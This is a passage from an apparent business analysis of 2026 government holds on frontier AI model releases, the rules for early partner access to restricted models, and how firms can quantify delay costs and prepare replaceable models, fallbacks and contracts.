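A two-week hold might leave one business unharmed and cause another to lose its biggest client. The harm depends mostly on what competitors can do in that time and what the business has already promised.

### When everyone waits

Hayes and colleagues describe most firms as "waiting together" during a review. For example, five firms might sell refund software to online retailers, and a new model would cut each firm's costs by a tenth. If officials hold the model for a month, all five go without the saving for that month, but none loses a client to another. Each firm may also lose less than the missed saving, because if all five had got the model together, competition would probably have pushed them to pass much of the saving on to the retailers. The retailers therefore bear part of the cost of the delay.

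A delay that spares one of the five is worse for the others, because the firm with early access can cut its prices or offer a service its rivals can't. The rivals will often catch up once they get the model, but the damage lasts if a customer has made a long commitment in the meantime, for example by signing a three-year contract, as a retailer might. A business can estimate this risk by checking which tenders and renewals fall in the weeks when a rival might have the model first.

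### Competitors who aren't waiting

The argument that firms wait together works best when they all depend on the same developer. In the summer of 2026, each hold affected one developer's models while the others kept releasing theirs. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model, on 30 June, according to Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases*. At that point, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still open to only about 20 companies. The programming newsletter codingwithroby noted that Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, followed on 8 July. GPT-5.6's general release came a day later. A firm that used only OpenAI's models therefore waited while some of its competitors got upgrades.

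Firms that use several developers' models are less exposed to a delay. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) looked at four popular apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects apps to many developers' models, and found that each used a mix of models.

A foreign competitor that relies on the same American model waits at least as long as an American firm, and in late June foreign companies waited longer for the restricted versions. A competitor that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't have to wait. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026), citing AFP, reported that the June restrictions had increased businesses' interest in open models, including Chinese ones.

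Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could hand Chinese rivals a victory. That warning applies mainly to companies that sell models. For a business that uses them, a hold in Washington gives a competitor with an open model a few more weeks before the business can pull ahead, but it doesn't improve the competitor's model.

The value of those weeks depends on the gap between open and closed models, which is shrinking. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared their scores on a widely used index of AI ability in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*. The best open model averaged about 48% of the top model's score in the three months from November 2025 and about 71% in the three months to late May, with a peak of 80%. A business with a closed model therefore has a smaller lead to lose than it did a year ago, but a long hold is more likely to let an open model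 catch up.

So far, few American businesses seem to have switched because of the holds. Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, tracks what its customers spend on AI. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reported that 6.1% of those paying for AI in July used platforms that offer open models, up 0.2 percentage points in a month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the figure for August at 6.4% and noted that the share using open models is probably lower, since the same platforms also sell access to closed models. The share was already rising before July, so the holds can't have caused all of this small increase. These figures cover American firms, so they don't show whether foreign competitors moved faster.

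### How much of a model's lead a hold takes up

A new model gives a business the biggest advantage before something better replaces it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, only six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*). Anthropic's gaps were longer. It launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Anthropic, 2026, *Release notes*), 12 weeks after Fable 5.

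The table shows the time from each announcement to the next, and the last column shows what share of that time an added 30-day delay would take up.

| Model | Later version | Days between | Known government hold | Share lost to the hold | Share a 30-day delay would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March | GPT-5.5, 23 April | About 42 | None | None | About 71% |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | GPT-5.6, 26 June | 64 | None | None | 47% |
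| Fable 5, 9 June | Fable 5.1, 1 September | 84 | 19 days | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 69 | 13 days | 19% | 43% |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Fable 5.2, 9 November | 69 | None known | Unknown | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 75 | None known | Unknown | 40% |

Each of the two holds took about a fifth of the held model's time as its developer's newest version. A 30-day delay would have taken more than a third of that time in every case.

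For a business that needs the best model from any developer, the loss is larger. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) estimates that a frontier model stays on top for 41 days on average, and 19 days is nearly half of that. But most businesses don't always need the top model. The customer-service firm from the earlier example needs a model it can trust with refunds, and once it has one, a slightly better model matters much less. Tunguz also found that large improvements arrive about every three and a half months. A 30-day delay is about 28% of that interval.

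A model also keeps its value after a successor appears. One that saves a firm money in August will still do so in October, so these percentages measure the lead lost to a delay, not the share of the model's total benefits lost.

If officials delayed every version by 15 days, rather than just one, and new versions came every 75 days, each version would still be the newest available for 75 days. But customers would spend a fifth of their time one version behind.

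### How soon businesses would have switched

A hold costs a business nothing until the day it would have started work on the model. Some businesses start almost at once. Fradkin studied three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025 and found that use of each new model jumped, then levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous Sonnet fell, but use of rival companies' models didn't change in any obvious way. If a model is held, customers will therefore probably keep using its predecessor more often than they switch to a competitor. But OpenRouter's traffic comes disproportionately from programming and role-playing apps, which may adopt new models faster than a bank or hospital would.

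PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think* reports a venture capital firm's survey in which 66% of developers had upgraded to a newer model from the company they already used. The firm wrote that switching "happens in weeks".

Evidence from 2026 shows that price matters too. In the month after Fable 5 returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp Economics Lab's sample bought from Anthropic, while GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of their Anthropic spending. Ramp attributes Fable's low share of tokens to its price, which was about twice Sol's. The shutdown may also have put some customers off, in which case the hold partly caused the low use in July.

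Customers took up Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 quickly. It came out on 24 July and accounted for 3.5% of July's spending on Anthropic, in the Ramp figures that Willison (2026) published. If total spending was even through the month, Opus 5's share was roughly 14% in its first eight days. Fable 5's share over the full month was 8%.

Much AI work doesn't use the newest models. Ramp found that Opus, Fable and Sol together supplied 45% of tokens, down from a peak of 53% in August, and heard from companies that had made cheaper models the default for all staff. Tunguz calculated that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models that scored more than 10% below the week's best. That figure excludes traffic through the developers' own services, where use of the top models is probably higher.

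Larger companies may be even slower to adopt new models. The analyst Dekate told CIO Dive that "fast followers" wait, and he recommends testing a model before believing the headlines. Codingwithroby's rule for July, when five frontier models appeared or returned in 16 days, was "read everything, switch nothing".

A hold can still delay a slow adopter. The delay is shorter than the hold only if the business would have left the model untouched for some of that time. If a bank's testers would have been busy with another project for the first three weeks, a 30-day hold delays the bank by nine days.

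### A fix that comes late

When the next model contains a fix, a delay hurts businesses even if their competitors have to wait too. Hayes and colleagues point out that a 30-day hold could leave companies with a known bug or security flaw for an extra month, and that smaller companies may have to take engineers off other work to build a workaround.

The cost of ordinary mistakes is easy to estimate. If the current model gets five refunds wrong each week and each mistake costs $300, a 44-day delay in fixing them costs about $9,400. The cost of a security flaw is harder to estimate, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, and descriptions of the repair could show attackers what to look for in the old version. A company whose customer records leak is no better off because its competitors had the same flaw.

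The hold causes this harm only if the developer can't repair the model already on sale. In 2025, OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent while it was on sale. A customer that knows about a flaw should ask for a similar repair before spending money on a workaround.

### What a customer can gain from a review

A review could spare customers a later withdrawal, which usually hurts more than a delay. If officials had found the technique described in Amazon's report before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic could have built its new classifier then, and customers would have waited longer for the model instead of losing access after launch.

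Fable 5's history is also the best reason not to rely on this. Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times and the government hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Calls from Amazon and at least five other companies then led to the shutdown within about a day.

Even a better review would have to prevent many withdrawals to pay for itself this way. Suppose a two-week review costs a firm $80,000 and a sudden withdrawal would cost it $600,000. The firm comes out ahead only if the review lowers the chance of withdrawal by more than 13 percentage points. In 2026, officials publicly forced one pair of models offline, among more than a dozen major launches, so the chance may not have been that high to begin with. A firm that would suffer exceptional damage from a withdrawal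 could still reasonably consider the review worth its cost.

A delay that gives defenders time to patch software also helps businesses that never use the new model. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses at first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). If a retailer's bank and software suppliers fix their flaws before criminals get a similar model, the retailer is safer too. But a few weeks may not be enough. By September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, software makers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws the model had found, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity.

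Regulated buyers might also trust a reviewed model more. TechTarget suggests that some customers may prefer a vendor that gives the government access. If a hospital or bank accepted the review in place of some of its own checks, it could recover part of the lost time. But it would currently have little to show an auditor, because officials publish no results. A test of hacking ability also reveals little about whether a model correctly answers questions about mortgages or drug doses.

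### A worked example with invented figures

The customer-service firm expects a new model to save it $40,000 a week once the model handles refunds. The firm has promised its largest client a launch date and owes a $200,000 penalty if it misses that date by more than 30 days. Its schedule has no slack, so each day of delay to the model delays its own launch by a day. The probabilities used earlier to estimate the length of a hold give a mean delay of 15.3 days and a 20% chance of a delay longer than 30 days. All these figures are invented.

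The expected loss has two parts:

- Missed savings: 15.3 ÷ 7 × $40,000 = about $87,000
- Penalty: 0.20 × $200,000 = $40,000

The total is about $127,000. For $60,000, the firm can prepare a fallback model that handles the simpler refunds. This would satisfy the client, avoiding the $40,000 penalty cost, and recover half of the missed savings, or about $44,000. The fallback would therefore save the firm about $84,000 on average, or about $24,000 after its cost.

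| Delay | Probability | Loss without the fallback | Loss with the fallback, including its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 50% | $0 | $60,000 |
| 14 days | 30% | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| 44 days | 15% | $451,000 | $186,000 |
| 90 days | 5% | $714,000 | $317,000 |
| Expected loss | | $127,000 | $104,000 |

In four cases out of five, the firm would have been better off without the fallback. It works like insurance, so a manager who judges it after one or two on-time launches will probably conclude that it was a waste of money. A small firm that couldn't survive a $714,000 loss might sensibly buy the fallback even if the fallback lost money on average.

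The result depends heavily on how much the model saves each week. The fallback costs $60,000 and removing the penalty is worth $40,000, so the other $20,000 has to come from recovered savings. The fallback recovers half the savings lost in a 15.3-day delay, or about 1.1 weeks' worth, so it loses money if the model saves less than about $18,000 a week. Without a penalty clause, it would lose money even at $40,000 a week, because it would recover only $44,000 in savings.

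Slack in the firm's schedule also reduces the expected loss. If its engineers couldn't have started for three weeks anyway, and the promised date already allowed for that, the mean delay to its launch falls to 6.9 days and only the 90-day outcome triggers the penalty. The expected loss drops to about $49,000, and the fallback is worth about $30,000, half its price.

The calculation covers only delays that the government causes. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its own researchers had safety concerns. A fallback would also help with delays like that, so it is worth more than this example suggests.

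### The price of not knowing the date

If the firm knew months ahead that the model would be exactly 15.3 days late, it would lose the same $87,000 in savings but would not owe the penalty. The other $40,000 of its expected loss comes entirely from the chance that the delay will be much longer than average. A certain delay of 22 days would cost about $126,000, slightly less than the expected cost of an uncertain delay that averages 15.3 days.

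Uncertainty also makes it hard to schedule people. Suppose the firm hires outside testers who need a fixed start date. If it books them for the developer's announced launch date, there is a 50% chance they will arrive before the model is available. To be 95% sure that the model is available first, the firm has to book them for 44 days after that date, and the model may then sit unused for weeks. On average, testing would start 46.3 days after the announced launch, and the missed savings would rise from about $87,000 to about $265,000.

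Few firms have to choose between those extremes. A firm whose own engineers can leave less urgent work when the model arrives avoids most of the extra $178,000. It should still give clients a later date than the one it hopes to meet, since promising a later date costs much less than planning to start the work later. Advertising and training for a client's staff are harder to reschedule, so a business that has to book them early gains the most from a reliable date, even if it is a week later than the average.

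## Getting access before general release

A business can try to get a model before general release. Until the spring of 2026, it had to persuade only the developer. Since June, it may also have to satisfy officials, who haven't published their criteria.

### When developers chose their own partners

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations, which used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic listed the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and set aside $100 million in credits to cover partners' use.

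On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice of organisations more fully than officials have explained their own choices. All the new partners maintained code that could lead to catastrophe if successfully attacked, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list. Many came from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The Financial Times reported that Samsung and NATO were among the new partners, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

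By that standard, an organisation qualifies if enough others depend on its code. A five-person team that maintains a widely used open-source library could qualify, while a retailer with 5,000 staff might not.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, by contrast, mostly gives security companies models that refuse fewer hacking-related requests, and those models aren't necessarily new. In June, two months after GPT-5.5's release, ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* described a partner scheme that let members build the model into the security products they sell. In August OpenAI split the programme into two tiers and added partners including Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Some members also got a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. A company that belongs to Daybreak may not get early access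 to OpenAI's next flagship model.

### How officials gained a say

The government influenced these lists before it had any written role. In April the White House objected to Anthropic adding 70 companies to Glasswing, which would have brought it to roughly 120 members, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denied that computing power was a constraint and described the talks with officials as collaborative. A month later Anthropic added twice as many organisations as officials had objected to, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with partners, the security industry and the government. It isn't known whether officials changed their minds or helped choose the names.

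The White House order of 2 June made official the government's role in choosing who gets early access. Section 3(b)(iii) lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The order doesn't settle who decides if they disagree. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* pointed out that the administration would effectively help to pick the members of programmes like Glasswing.

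Later that month, officials went beyond collaboration to deciding who could have access. Axios reported that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview, and that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. On the same day, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a list of the organisations that could use Mythos 5 again.

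CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported on 17 July that the Trump administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future rollouts. CNBC also reported that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched that week, would put officials in charge of approving companies' access.

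A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, repeating the denial given when GPT-5.6 went on sale. This is hard to accept as a description of June, when the Commerce Department had named the permitted users of one model in a legal document, but it might be true of what came afterwards. CNBC's claims about future releases rest on anonymous sources. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) retells CNBC's report, so it adds no confirmation.

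Gold Eagle's role, as publicly described, is also narrower. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes a voluntary body that coordinates finding and fixing flaws and has no licensing requirement. CNBC reported that the clearinghouse had left Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt, but Daybreak added members a few weeks later. Officials may have approved the new members, or OpenAI may have chosen them on its own.

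### Checking the figure of 100 organisations

Accounts of the June restrictions often mention that about 100 organisations had access. The number seems to come from Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which reported on the evening of 26 June that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for "more than 100 US institutions". Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) gave the same figure the next day.

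Other reporters who saw Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter were vaguer about the size of the list. According to the summary in GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models*, The Wall Street Journal wrote of "dozens of companies and partners", while NPR's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* called the list small. GovConWire, citing The Epoch Times, reported that the department had given neither a number nor its criteria. The most likely explanation is that the names were in a separate attachment, Annex A, which some reporters may not have seen.

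The figure of more than 100 is plausible only as a count of the US organisations that officials allowed to use Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic was still restoring their access that day. The count excludes participants in the GPT-5.6 preview and Glasswing's foreign members, and it was out of date four days later, when the controls ended.

| Group | Size | Who chose | Known basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
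| First Glasswing partners, April | About 50 | Anthropic | They build or maintain critical software |
| Glasswing expansion, 2 June | About 150 more | Anthropic, after working with officials and others | Damage an attack could do, plus unpublished security requirements |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | About 20 | OpenAI, with government approval according to Axios | Not published |
| Mythos 5 users, 26 June | More than 100, according to Semafor | Commerce Department | "Trusted partners" running or defending infrastructure |
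| Partners under the August framework | Unknown | Developers and officials together, under the order | The order's two broad purposes |

The last row matters most to anyone applying now, but little information has come out since August. Axios reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership could be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued that month to enforce its Freedom of Information Act request for the framework.

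### Does secrecy favour large companies?

On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing it only with the largest AI companies could distort the market, help those companies capture their regulator and entrench their models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) likewise argues that a developer that has seen the rules can plan its tests and launch schedule around them, while a newcomer may learn of a requirement only when its model is nearly finished.

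That argument is about developers, and the August framework's exemption for open models weakens it. Because of the exemption, many of the small developers the framework leaves uninformed don't have to go through the review. They would still lose out if customers came to prefer models with official recognition, or if officials ended the exemption without much warning. An official also told Axios that the White House was engaging with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which partly answers the argument.

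Downstream users worry about who gets a head start. Hayes and colleagues write that if trusted-partner status brings a real commercial advantage, the selection process may matter as much as the models. A bank with a Washington office can ask officials what they want, while a smaller competitor that has never seen the criteria can't tailor its application to them and may not learn why if it is turned down.

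Defenders of restricted access can reply that it is meant to favour some organisations. The order gives strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure as a reason for early access, and a flaw in a major operating system endangers far more people than one in a small firm's booking software. By Anthropic's count, the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. First come, first served would have been a poor way to distribute the model they used. Smaller organisations can benefit too, because section 2(c)(iii) of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

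The reply is a good defence of choosing partners by importance, but it doesn't explain why the criteria have to be secret. Anthropic published its main criterion in June without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The order's other purpose, "secure innovation", could also cover almost any commercial use. If officials limited partners to defensive work until general release, a bank could patch its systems early without also launching a new loan product before its competitors. That would remove most of the objection. It isn't known whether the framework has such a rule.

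Large companies were getting early access before any of this was secret, though. Anthropic had already included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase in Glasswing two months before the order. Publishing the framework would help small firms apply, but it wouldn't make their software more important.

### Routes for a mid-sized firm

A firm should first decide whether it wants early access to defend its systems or to improve its product, because the routes are different.

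**A developer's security programme** suits a firm that maintains widely used software or sells security services. OpenAI asks prospective Daybreak partners to fill in an interest form and contacts those whose work fits. Anthropic now accepts applications for access to Mythos 5.2 from organisations in security and biomedical research.

**A managed service** is more realistic for a firm that only wants its own systems checked. OpenAI says that under one Daybreak arrangement, trained staff at a partner company operate the model and give the customer the results. The customer does not need to qualify for access to the model.

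**Commercial early testing** suits companies that want to improve their products. Stripe and IMC tested Fable 5 this way before its launch. Hayes and colleagues note that some developers have started with small groups of partners before expanding to others and to leading Fortune 500 companies, so a growing company may struggle to get in. Its best argument is probably that it can offer a demanding test the developer can learn from. The order also makes this route less certain because it doesn't specify whether an ordinary customer testing a covered model counts as a trusted partner whom officials help to select.

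Cloud providers deliver restricted models but don't necessarily decide who gets them. Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but an ordinary account with one of those companies didn't make a customer a partner. The provider's account manager may still know which previews are accepting applicants.

**Government and sector bodies** are mainly useful to infrastructure operators. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) advises the kinds of hospitals, banks and utilities named in the order to follow guidance from CISA. Banks also have FS-ISAC, where financial companies share warnings about threats. Such a body is more likely to pass on news of a flaw than to supply a model. Mondaq notes that participants will have to work out how the body fits with the new clearinghouse.

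### What a partner may have to accept

The law firm WSGR warns that trusted partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration with the government. A firm should ask what it must report, to whom, and whether the duty ends when the model is generally released. Details of an unpatched flaw are especially sensitive. When Gold Eagle launched, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) said it was unclear how companies would join or how the clearinghouse would protect such information. It added that bank regulators might later refer to the initiative in their guidance, so examiners could come to expect participation even though it is voluntary.

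Price is a smaller obstacle. At Mythos Preview's rates, a trial with 200 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens would have cost $7,500 before any credits, and legal review of the terms could easily cost more.

Staff nationality can decide whether a firm can use the model at all. The June controls covered foreign nationals and every location outside the United States, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban applied to foreign employees of American companies and security staff at international partners. The letter of 26 June, quoted by Semafor, relaxed the ban for the organisations in Annex A "and their foreign national employees".

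Suppose a Chicago company on that list had an Indian engineer on a work visa, a subsidiary in Poland and contractors employed by an outside agency. The engineer could use Mythos 5 again. The subsidiary probably needed its own place on the list because it is a separate legal entity. The contractors probably weren't covered because they weren't the company's employees. Before applying, a firm should therefore record everyone who would use the model, with their employer, location and immigration status. It should take legal advice before moving anyone off the project, because US law restricts discrimination by citizenship.

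A company's foreign ownership and partnerships may also affect its early access. Semafor reported that US officials were concerned about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That makes the story about SK Telecom more credible but doesn't confirm that officials ordered Anthropic to cut the carrier off.

### When early access isn't worth seeking

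Most firms that want a better product don't need Mythos, the restricted version, because Fable is the same underlying model. Mythos's extra hacking ability doesn't help with handling refunds or summarizing documents.

The head start may also be short. Companies in the GPT-5.6 preview got the models 13 days before everyone else. If the customer-service firm had been one of them, it could have finished its six weeks of tests on 7 August instead of 20 August. At the invented saving of $40,000 a week used earlier, those 13 days are worth about $74,000. If applying costs the firm $20,000 in legal and engineering time, it needs at least a 27% chance of acceptance to break even. The preview had about 20 places, so few mid-sized firms had that good a chance.

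Even $74,000 is probably too high, because the firm has to repeat some of its tests if the developer adjusts the preview model's filters before general release. A firm gains nothing from early access if its engineers are busy until the release date or its clients won't accept a new version until their next contract.

A firm has much more reason to apply for early access if it runs systems that attackers want to break into. If a regional hospital group finds a serious flaw two weeks early, it may prevent a disaster, which would matter more than any saving on refunds.

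### Keep public products off restricted models

A firm that gets early access should use the time to test its product and repair its own systems. It shouldn't offer customers a service that works only while the firm stays on a partner list. The first Mythos 5 users lost the model three days after launch. When Lutnick restored it to some of them, he kept the right to change the approved list at any time and bring back licensing, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access after the controls ended.

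Customers can also lose access to a model after general release, as Fable 5's did. The research firm Gartner called that shutdown the first time a government had blocked a model customers were already using, and warned that it probably wouldn't be the last, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). But when a public model is shut down, the developer loses sales, the press notices and thousands of customers demand its return. Officials could drop a single firm from a partner list without anyone else hearing about it, and the firm's competitors would still have the model.

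Daybreak partners that sell security services are an exception, because OpenAI's programme exists partly to put its models into their products. They should still be able to serve customers with a generally available model, and should tell buyers which features would stop working without the restricted one.

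## Preparing systems, contracts and roadmaps for an unknown date

Most businesses won't get early access, so they need to plan for a model being released late or suddenly becoming unavailable. The same six steps prepare a firm for both.

### Step 1: List what depends on a model

The list needs a line for each job a model does, because one product may use several models. The customer-service firm's list from the earlier example might look like this once the refund feature is running.

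| Job | Model | How the firm gets it | If the model stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering shoppers' questions | An older frontier model | Developer's API | Every client notices within minutes |
| Deciding refunds | The newest frontier model | Developer's API | Refunds queue until staff decide them |
| Summarising support calls | Unknown | Inside bought software | Managers lose their weekly report |
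| Helping engineers write code | Several | Subscription to a coding tool | Engineers work more slowly |

Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* recommends ranking such jobs by how critical they are, how much the model does without a person, how easily someone can reverse its actions and how much the job depends on that model. Refunds rank high because the money is hard to get back. The list should also record which employees and contractors use each model and where they work, since the June controls were based on nationality.

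Models that a firm buys directly are easy to list. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says, for example, that customers can export their usage from the company's console by model and by API key, the code that identifies each program making requests. If nobody can match a key in the export to an entry on the list, the list is incomplete.

Models inside bought software are harder to find. Make, which sells tools for automating office work, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that automations using two older Claude models would fail after that date. An office manager could easily have built such an automation without telling the engineers. Forrester's *Total Recall* suggests asking suppliers for an AI bill of materials (a list of the models inside a product) and asking whether they have tested fallbacks of their own.

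Suppliers don't always volunteer which underlying models they use. The IANS news report *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

A small firm can't investigate every supplier, so it should start with those whose failure would stop a job near the top of the ranking. It can then check the list for gaps by blocking one model for an hour in a test copy of its systems and noting anything that breaks but isn't listed.

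### Step 2: Make the model replaceable

The firm should keep its prompts (the written instructions a model receives), tests, records of past conversations and definitions of tools, such as "look up this order", outside any one developer's service. The product can then send refund requests to an internal program, with a single settings file determining which model handles them. An engineer can change models by editing one line in that file instead of searching the code for every mention of a model's name.

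Many firms also use a gateway, software that gives different developers' models a common interface. A firm can reach a replacement model through its gateway, but the model may still be unsuitable. Even two models from the same developer can accept different requests. In the API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed three settings, including "temperature", which controls how much answers vary. Requests that still include any of these settings fail.

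Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe a replacement in a live product. Their employer, Verint, runs a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for contact-centre staff. Its model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to retire, and eleven possible replacements had passed the company's checks on matters such as privacy and cost. A common interface could have connected the product to any of them, but most had a problem:

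- Two open models from OpenAI couldn't reliably produce the output format the product required. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same trouble until the team added examples to the prompt.
- Amazon's Nova Micro gave about 9 percentage points fewer correct answers than the old model on Verint's own questions. The team also rejected two models that it couldn't show to be better than the old one.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than the old model but took 1.89 seconds to answer those questions, against 1.06.
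- Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate, but Verint could get it in only one of the four extra regions it needed outside the United States.

The old prompt caused less trouble than the team expected. They tried three ways of rewriting it for one of the finalists, and none was clearly better. This is encouraging, but Verint was moving from a small 2024 model to newer ones, and the task was to write short answers based on supplied documents. A firm that falls back from a flagship to an older model is moving in the opposite direction, and handling refunds also requires the model to use tools.

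*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the examples in prompts as far as possible for one model, then ran the shortened prompts on five others, ten times for each pairing. How well a prompt transferred varied with both the original model and the new one. A firm that trims its prompts to save money should therefore keep the full versions for its fallback model.

Changing models can also impair the notes that some AI agents keep on past conversations. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) measured this effect across 48 histories. Swapping the model that wrote the notes caused a small loss on average, but results differed greatly between the two directions of migration. Search indexes had a separate problem. They find old records by converting text into lists of numbers, and different conversion models produce incompatible lists. An index that mixed old and new lists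 left seven percentage points of accuracy unrecovered. Repairs that used the raw history also did better than those limited to the stored notes. A firm should therefore keep the original conversations and finish converting an index before relying on it.

A fallback model's safety filters and prices need their own tests. The model might refuse to discuss a disputed payment because the shopper mentioned a stolen card. It might also cost more per refund, even at a lower price per token, if it uses more tokens to reach a decision.

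The tests have to be large enough to detect uncommon errors. If a fallback decides 300 past refunds correctly, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because dividing three by the number of error-free tests gives a rough upper limit at 95% confidence. For a firm that handles 1,000 refunds a week, that could mean ten weekly mistakes. Automated grading adds error too. On Verint's own questions, the best automatic grader accepted an estimated 37.5% of the answers that people had judged wrong. Casey and colleagues corrected for this by having three people grade a sample first, which other firms can also do.

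Passing once isn't enough either, because products and models change. If the firm sends a small share of live requests to the fallback every week, a failure will show up in a few answers before the firm has to rely on the fallback. Wrong answers are more dangerous than error messages, which at least alert someone, so the firm should record which model produced each answer and have staff check a sample.

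### Step 3: Choose the fallback

An older model from the same developer is usually the cheapest fallback to prepare, because the firm's security staff have already approved the developer and the firm has a contract with it. Older models stayed on sale through both June holds. But this fallback won't help if the developer has an outage or officials restrict all of its models.

Anthropic may also retire the older model, with at least 60 days' notice. It retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on Monday 15 June 2026, three days after it switched off Fable 5. A customer that had planned to move from Opus 4 to Fable 5 lost both, though it could still move to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has promised not to retire Opus 4.8 before 28 May 2027, but it will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service for Claude models set their own retirement dates, so cloud customers have to check those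 separately.

A review could widen this gap. Suppose a developer announces on 1 February that a model will retire on 2 April, and a firm plans to replace it with a successor due on 1 March. If officials hold the successor for 44 days, it arrives on 14 April, 12 days after the old model retires. The firm's six weeks of testing would extend the gap to almost eight weeks. To avoid this, the firm should plan its move to a model already on sale and treat the successor as a later upgrade.

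A backup model from a rival developer protects a firm against trouble at its main supplier, but it requires a second contract, another security check and a full set of tests. The backup should be a model that has been on sale for some time. On 26 June 2026, Fable 5 was offline and only about 20 companies could use GPT-5.6, so a plan to swap one developer's newest model for the other's would have failed for almost every firm.

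An open-weight model run on the firm's own servers is the only one of these options that a developer can't switch off or retire. The firm has to pay for the servers and the staff to run them, which makes more sense for a business with steady, heavy use than for one that needs a backup model for three weeks.

### Chinese open weights as a fallback

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and businesses use them. Verint picked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as its main replacement because it was cheap, accurate and available in every region. Airbnb's assistant for guests and hosts uses customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, the news agency IANS reported.

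The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House's select committee on China in November that objects to this trend. The Republican chairmen compare it to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They make several other objections:

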